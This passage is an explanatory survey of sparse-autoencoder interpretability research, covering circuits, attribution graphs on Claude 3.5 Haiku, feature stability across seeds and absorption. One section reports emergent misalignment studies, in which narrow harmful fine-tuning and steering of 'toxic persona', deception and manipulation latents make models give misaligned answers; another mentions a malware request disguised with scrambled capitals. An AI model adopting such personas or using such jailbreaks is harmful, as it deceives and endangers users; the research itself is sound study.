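If the slope is 0.4 and the latent goes from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.2. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all latents. A slope at a single point can be inaccurate when the model's response is curved, so Marks and colleagues used slopes at ten points between a and a′. They kept the latents whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold and estimated the connections between them in a similar way. The reconstruction errors also count as nodes, so the circuit includes whatever the SAEs failed to capture.

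Two scores measure how good such a circuit is. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit C is fixed at its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 2.6, the faithfulness is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. If that remainder scores 1.2, the completeness is 0.1, so the circuit has missed little. *RelP* (2025) describes an ideal circuit as one that scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. It used the same SAEs with a different way of estimating effects, and found more faithful circuits in some settings.

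Fewer than 100 nodes in the latent circuit accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the performance, but doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds.

This comparison is biased toward the latents in two ways. First, a single error node can carry an entire vector, far more than a neuron can. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance fell severely. Second, they use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector, including those of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The result is therefore weak evidence about circuits built from MLP neurons, which later work has re-examined.

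The team also studied a circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to understand in detail, and found two routes. In one, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect the end of the intervening clause carry the subject's number to that point. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it explained about a fifth of the model's behaviour.

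### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in these data, so the classifier could fit the labels using either one.

Their method, SHIFT, needs no further labels. They computed the circuit of 67 latents behind the classifier's answers and read the examples for each latent. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women, and ablated all 55. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the original data. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

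| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on gender. SHIFT with retraining came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Using neurons instead worked much less well, even though the team chose them with balanced labels that SHIFT did not use. People could not apply SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them.

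SHIFT is good evidence that the labels of those latents were accurate enough to act on, because profession accuracy should have suffered if the readers had misjudged many of them. However, the researchers built the gender cue into the data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person would recognise an unexpected cue.

### Transcoders

Circuits of SAE latents are hard to trace through an MLP, whose neurons lie between one layer's latents and the next layer's. These neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of one latent depends on which others are active. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active latents, avoids this problem.

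Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡa¹ + D²→ˡa² + … + Dˡ→ˡaˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the activations of that layer's latents, ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output, and each D is a decoder from one layer to another. A concept that the model repeats through ten layers may then need one latent instead of ten.

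Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

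### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The analysis has five steps:

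1. Run Haiku on the prompt, and record the attention patterns, which determine how much each token's position takes from the others. Keep them fixed, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its vectors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add an error node wherever its output differs from the original. The result, the local replacement model, now matches Haiku exactly on this prompt.
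3. Calculate the direct effect of each active latent on each later one. This is the first latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, because the first two steps have removed every other nonlinearity between them.
4. Discard nodes and connections with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Read the remaining latents, and group those with similar roles by hand.

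The resulting network of nodes and effects is an attribution graph. The effects on a node sum to its total input. Suppose a latent for saying "Austin" receives 2.0 from Texas latents, 1.5 from latents for saying a capital, 0.4 directly from Dallas latents and 0.1 from an error node. Its total input is 4.0, half of which comes from the Texas latents. An error node has no inputs, so nobody can trace its contribution further back.

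In the graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, which combined with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seemed to use both the two-step method and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Haiku itself, inhibiting each group by clamping its latents to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the group for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for saying a capital made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

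To test the middle step more directly, the team identified latents for California using a version of the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had used only a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. Some swaps to places that are not US states required a stronger intervention.

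Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They say that even in those cases, the account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Fixed attention patterns cause many of the failures. When Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Unusual text causes other failures. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution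 graphs, according to Neuronpedia.

### Persona latents

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples of a narrow task sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Steering has also helped to explain this effect, called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined which SAE latents could produce it and found that latent number 10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment.

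The researchers called this latent the "toxic persona" latent because they concluded that it represents a simulated character rather than one trait. They relied on several kinds of evidence. The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, it fired most on those that ask the model to play a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they activated the latent artificially. The evidence about its effects supports "toxic" well, but "persona" is less certain because a latent for a hostile tone would also fire on many quotations from villains.

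*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single latents made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and reduced the rate in misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these latents and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

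Fine-tuning changed the latents, and reversing a change largely removed the bad behaviour, which is stronger causal evidence than the Golden Gate experiment provides. The latents must therefore overlap with something the misaligned models depended on, although another set of directions might capture it as well or better.

### What latents respond to and what they do

Catalogues label latents by their inputs, but the same latent may have a different effect in each context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent the effects are. They ablated one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed:

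Δ = (scores with the latent removed from the reconstruction) − (scores with the full reconstruction)

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error cancels out of the comparison. Each context gives one vector Δ. If a latent always has the same effect, its vectors all point in the same direction.

Researchers compared two kinds of latent in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Value-like latents carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one copying task, the prompt contains random words, including "berry enlarged", and the model must produce "enlarged" when the words before it appear again. A latent that supports copying should make "enlarged" more likely here and a different word more likely in the next prompt.

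Across three SAE designs, few latents had effects in a single consistent direction. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered. Value-like latents more often had effects with a simple structure, but that structure usually spanned several directions. A latent can therefore have a clear label and a real effect without being a reliable control. The study covers only one layer of one small model, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

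Hoang and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Arad and co-workers that distinguishes input latents, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output latents, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Choosing latents by the examples that activate them most strongly can miss the ones that would produce the desired change.

### Other directions would also steer

A successful intervention shows that a direction has an effect. It doesn't follow that the direction is one of the model's own units. For a small push of size c along a direction v of length one,

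change in output ≈ c × (v · g)

where g holds the slopes of the output with respect to each coordinate. Any direction that isn't perpendicular to g changes the output. One at 60° to g has half the effect of a push along g itself, and doubling the push makes up the difference. A latent that is tilted 10° away from the right direction, like those in the toy test with too few active latents, keeps 98% of the effect. Steering can hardly detect that kind of error.

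Defenders can reply that most directions overlap with g very little. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction would typically need a push 100 times as large as a push along g, which would disturb everything else in the model. Templeton and colleagues also built alternative directions for seven concepts by subtracting the activations of one or two negative examples from those of positive ones. Two of these steered about as well as the latents, and the other five did not work usefully. But the team had selected seven cases in which steering with a latent already worked, and simpler methods have often done better in larger comparisons.

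Some interventions have effects too specific to come from an arbitrary change to the activations. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing them and activating a latent for "green" changed the final word, but only when the team intervened at the line break. The timing supports their view that Haiku had planned the rhyme at that point, before writing the second line.

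Even precise edits are limited evidence about units of meaning, though. Hoang and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random components supported causal edits about as well as fully trained ones.

### Pushes beyond the normal range

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents to values outside the range observed in the training data. At about 100 times a latent's maximum observed value, Sonnet often repeated one token indefinitely. At ten times the maximum, its text was coherent, but later layers still received vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Negative values are also artificial because the encoder never produces them. Effects seen under these conditions may come from a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers.

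The team suspects that large pushes are necessary because a concept normally activates several related latents, and they changed only one. Ameisen and colleagues similarly think that their interventions reach only part of each mechanism. These explanations are plausible, but they imply that the single latent is only part of what the model uses.

It is better to intervene with values that the model itself produces. Marks and colleagues set each latent to the value it had on a matching sentence, so each individual latent stayed within its normal range. Ablation doesn't require an extreme value either, but it can miss a latent's effect when other latents duplicate it.

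### Evidence from a replacement model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which can produce the same answer as Haiku by a different mechanism. Its error nodes guarantee that the outputs match on the original prompt, whatever the mechanism. In one graph of the research model, a cross-layer transcoder represented Copenhagen with latents in the first layer only. A transcoder with separate latents for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another across many layers. If the original model also uses this reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

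Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as hypotheses and test them in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first. When they applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the replacement model used to build the graphs, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. These changes differed more with each further layer.

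Some of the checks are also easier to pass than they look. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost certain to match the graph, because the same weights determine both. The drop in the Texas latents after the team inhibited Dallas is therefore weak evidence. The answer "Sacramento" is much better evidence, because it depends on all of Haiku's later computation. Lindsey and colleagues also give most weight to changes in the output, and they fixed their labels and groups before measuring those changes.

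The swap moved whole groups of latents, so it is evidence that the model steps from state to capital, but it doesn't show that any one latent is a unit of the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent for saying "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and the latents became more specific as the dictionary grew.

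## Repeating the extraction with other seeds, other sizes and random networks

If latents are a network's own units, repeating the extraction should produce the same ones, and a network that has learned nothing should not yield latents that look just as good. Researchers have tested this by changing the SAE's random starting weights (set by its seed), the size of its dictionary, and the network it is applied to.

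Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic latent again in a second transformer, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds.

### The same data with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order, so that only the seed differed. Because the order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they had to match the latents of one SAE to those of the other. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one), running it once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder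 directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer from different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, which helps explain why earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries had found over 90% agreement.

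A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart. A latent for red circles that points halfway between perpendicular directions for "red" and "circle" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it could be counted as a match for either.

Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had almost nothing in common with it, so anyone who had trained only that SAE would have missed it.

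To estimate how likely each latent is to reappear in another run, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

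The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels were more often about spelling, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents. To allow for the difference in frequency, the team deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, deleting the unstable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

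### Different latents in the same region

Two runs can also find the same region of activation space but divide it into different features. Suppose several features lie in one plane. Three directions spaced evenly around the plane can reconstruct any vector in it from positive amounts, and so can the same three directions rotated within the plane. The loss does not necessarily favour either set.

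Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied nearly the same region in each run. That region is much larger than a plane, though, and by the team's measure fills about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The team says this mechanism can produce unstable latents but may not account for all of them.

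Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that crowded latents were more reproducible than isolated ones in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected isolated latents to be the most reproducible, because a crowded region leaves more room for alternative choices. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone identifies the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Matched latents also fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just neighbouring directions that happened to pass the threshold.

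With three seeds, 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at a time, 56% when 128 could, and only 3% when 256 could. The 3% is partly due to a failed dictionary, in which only about a fifth of the latents fired often enough to study. Even among those, just 16% were stable.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents would change with more training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million but shared only 2% of its latents. At 50 million vectors, the share rose to 29%.

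### Larger dictionaries

When a dictionary grows, some of its latents split, as the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did, and others cover concepts that the smaller dictionary missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined both changes systematically. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs on GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

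To test completeness, they inserted single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the stitched SAE was representing the same thing twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. When the SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger one were new in this sense, including one for the phrase "make sure".

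To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked a latent's label out of five options 73% of the time when given the labels of its active meta-latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

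This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain many compounds, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A shared component also doesn't prove that a feature is a compound. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features that occurred together could end up with similar directions when the model was short of dimensions, even though they were constructed as separate features. A separate Einstein feature might therefore point partly in the "scientist" direction without being made from it.

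### Absorption

Splitting can also leave a general latent with holes in it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to features that form a hierarchy. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. On most S-words the activation vector contains p, and on "short" it contains p + c. Two dictionaries can rebuild both cases perfectly:

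| Input | Separate latents for p and c | Latents for p and for p + c combined |
|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | S latent at 1, total 1 | S latent at 1, total 1 |
| "short" | S latent at 1 and "short" latent at 1, total 2 | "short" latent at 1.41, total 1.41 |

As with the red circle, the L1 penalty favours the dictionary with the lower total, which here is the one whose S latent does not fire on "short". The encoder can learn this easily, because an encoder row of p − c for the S latent has a dot product of 1 with p and 0 with p + c. A limit on the number of active latents also favours this solution, because it uses one latent instead of two.

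Chanin and colleagues first confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present.

They then found the same pattern in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", and its direction has a small S component. Its cosine with a linear probe for "starts with S" is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on Gemma's ability to name the first letter of "short".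 When the team removed the S component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. In SAEs with few active latents, the first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. With many active latents, they missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often. None of them matched a linear probe. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most for monitoring a behaviour such as deception, because it is hard to predict which cases a latent will miss.

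### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and co-workers introduced in 2025, are a partial fix. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the latents have a fixed order, and training requires several reconstructions at once: one from the first small group, one from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors. Since some reconstructions use only the early latents, training encourages those latents to represent broad concepts.

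Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is not. On the word "short", the first group can reconstruct only p, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the S latent does not fire, the error is 2. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the loss and save only 0.59λ in the L1 penalty, or 0.12 at λ = 0.2. The grouping protects against absorption only when the parent latent (here S) enters before the child ("short"). If both are in the same group, the original incentive for absorption returns.

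Martin-Linares and Ling report that, on Gemma-2-2B, the nested design substantially reduces absorption, splitting and the merging of features while keeping reconstruction competitive. It takes more compute to train, its latents can still be redundant or compound, and retraining does not reliably produce the same ones. In the harder of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, it recovered a few more features of medium frequency than the other designs but missed some of the most common ones.

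Martin-Linares and Ling tried to isolate a dependable core of latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents seven times. From the smallest group of latents in each run, they kept those that accounted for 90% of the group's estimated effect on Gemma's predictions, and carried their encoder directions into the next run. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two runs. The runs did not find these 197 independently, because each run after the first reused encoder directions from the one before.

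### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs find meaningful-looking latents even in random networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

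A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and used each label to predict which tokens in a text activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

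A random network can pass this test because it preserves structure already in the text. If the input is a sum of a few directions, α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives α₁Wφ₁ + α₂Wφ₂, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An SAE can find these directions. A latent that fires only on the word "dog" then gets an excellent label, even though the network was never trained.

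In the trained models, however, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result from Heap and colleagues shows that a high average label score is weak evidence that SAEs learn something from training. Given the difference in latents, they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from it.

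Repeating the extraction with different seeds is a better check than scoring the features' labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of features that recurred across seeds collapsed, although the labels could still score well.

### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move as long as their cosine with the starting value was at least 0.8. The main tests used the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

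| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Scores this close are a serious problem for anyone who cites them as proof that an SAE has found the network's features. But calling the soft-frozen version "random" understates how much it can learn, because its latents can turn substantially towards real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, which gives it a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.02 with any given feature.

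The soft-frozen baseline came from the observation that, during ordinary training, the loss levels off while the decoder directions are still near their starting points. If many latents never move far, that would also help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds end up with different latents.

### Circles and structured errors

Some disagreement between dictionaries may arise because the network's features are not single directions. Leask and colleagues recount that Engels and co-workers found one example in GPT-2, a circle representing the days of the week, by combining the outputs of a cluster of SAE latents. An SAE can represent seven points on a circle perfectly with seven latents, but a reader could not tell from any of their labels that Sunday lies next to Monday.

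If a feature takes every value around a circle of radius one, and only one latent may be active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave a squared error of up to 0.19. Using 30 latents reduces the error to at most 0.01, but the catalogue then lists one feature 30 times. Rotating all the latents by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and co-workers (2026), who argue on such grounds that researchers should expect different seeds to divide multi-dimensional concepts differently. In a plane, a cosine threshold of 0.7 would not detect the rotation, because one of seven evenly spaced latents is always within 26 degrees of any direction, but the same threshold would often detect it in regions with more dimensions.

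A curved arrangement can also make a concept impossible to pick out with latents. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active has no dents or holes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that requiring a group of latents to be active together cannot separate a concept from other things that lie between the concept's members. For example, if the weekdays form a ring with something else at its centre, any such group that covers all the weekdays also covers the centre.

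An SAE's reconstruction error also has structure. When a feature lies on a circle, the error is largest midway between two latents, so it depends on the feature's value. Leask and colleagues compared the errors of their two smallest SAEs on text that did and did not activate the "make sure" latent, which only the larger of the two has. The larger SAE's squared error was 2.23 when the latent was inactive and 2.52 when it was active. The smaller SAE's rose twice as much, from 2.70 to 3.29. The pattern was similar on average for the other latents found only in the larger SAE. Part of the reconstruction error therefore consists of concepts that the dictionary lacks, and treating the error as noise would hide them.

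### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), is the strongest defence of a unique set of features. It argues that much of this variation is what we should see if a network has a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and researchers train dictionaries too small or too sparse to capture them all.

The theory assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, with positive strengths. The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the vector. Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for the case in which every combination of K directions occurs with freely varying strengths. In that case, no other dictionary (set of directions) of the same size can rebuild every vector from K directions at a time,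 and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K directions for some vectors.

The earlier example, in which a dictionary with one latent for each coloured shape needed fewer active latents than the true features did, gave a different result because every feature had strength 1. One merged direction could therefore rebuild every red circle. If red can have strength 0.9 while circle has strength 0.4, or the other way round, one direction is not enough. How well the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how freely the strengths of its features vary. A feature such as "this token is 'short'" may be nearly binary, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in this kind of case.

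Real SAEs are smaller than the theory's full dictionary and only approximate the vectors. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It says that an SAE with m latents and the right sparsity recovers the most common atoms in its training data, and that a larger SAE recovers more of them. More exactly, it recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + …)

where pᵢ is how often atom i is active, C is a constant, and the sum runs over all atoms rarer than the m most common. The theorem requires that no two atoms always occur together, but a third theorem extends it to hierarchies. There it guarantees latents that fire in the same places as the parent and each child, though their directions may differ from the atoms' own.

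The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as √m, where m is the number of latents. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 atoms for 4,096 latents. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs can recover a much larger share of the atoms.

The researchers tested three predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Such models turn a text into one vector, mainly so that software can find similar texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of 90 million texts.

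The first prediction is that latents in small dictionaries persist in larger ones. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini model's latents and 69% of the other model's had a match in all five larger dictionaries, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave 60% and 66%.

SAEs trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both. When SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on different collections, for example one built from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26% and 59% of the latents matched. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

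The third prediction is that a parent latent lost to splitting comes back when the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. On average, the SAEs detected each level best at one of the two largest sizes. The clearest example of a lost and recovered parent is the Gemini model's latent for inputs that begin with "a". The table shows how many of the inputs with each two-letter beginning this latent detected.

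| Dictionary size | Active latents per text | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken over part of the parent, as in absorption. Peng and colleagues compare such mixtures to molecules, which separate into atoms when the dictionary is large enough.

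But the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents per text. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same number, the dip disappeared. The parent's return is therefore better evidence that too low a limit on active latents causes splitting than that a larger dictionary fixes it. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low a limit distorts an SAE's latents.

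Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the curved features. They show that features with single directions can trace out a curve if the features' strengths are correlated in the right way, and that small sets of the paper's latents recover such curves for dates and colours.

### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things. Paulo and Belrose counted all the latents in two large dictionaries, and most of those latents fire rarely. Peng and colleagues took the latents in a small dictionary and looked for them in larger ones. Under the recovery principle, common latents should persist and rare ones should vary, and in GPT-2 the stable latents did fire more often than the unstable ones. The number of stable latents can also rise while their share falls. Paulo and Belrose's 42% of 32,768 latents is about 14,000, and their 30% of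 131,072 is about 39,000, although the two figures come from different models.

Persistence across sizes and datasets does not show that the shared latents reflect what the network learned, either. A random network can pass on sparse structure from its input, so some latents might persist because of the texts. A version of the embedding model with random weights would control for this possibility, which principal components do not.

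The results on absorption are harder to reconcile. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity does not solve it, whereas Peng and colleagues recovered a parent by allowing more active latents. The two groups may disagree partly because they judged success differently. Even the recovered latent missed 7% of the inputs that begin with "ap", and Chanin and colleagues were looking for such exceptions. The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied also described individual tokens inside language models rather than whole texts, and Peng and colleagues say the next step is to test their theory on language models' internal activations.

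The sharpest conflict is over the number of active latents. If common SAEs allow too few, raising the limit should bring their latents closer to the atoms, and SAEs with different seeds should agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2, where raising the limit from 32 to 80 cut the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend in Pythia, and so did Paulo and Belrose. This is consistent with the atomic theory if the right number for these layers is below 32, but then too strict a limit cannot explain why their SAEs disagree.

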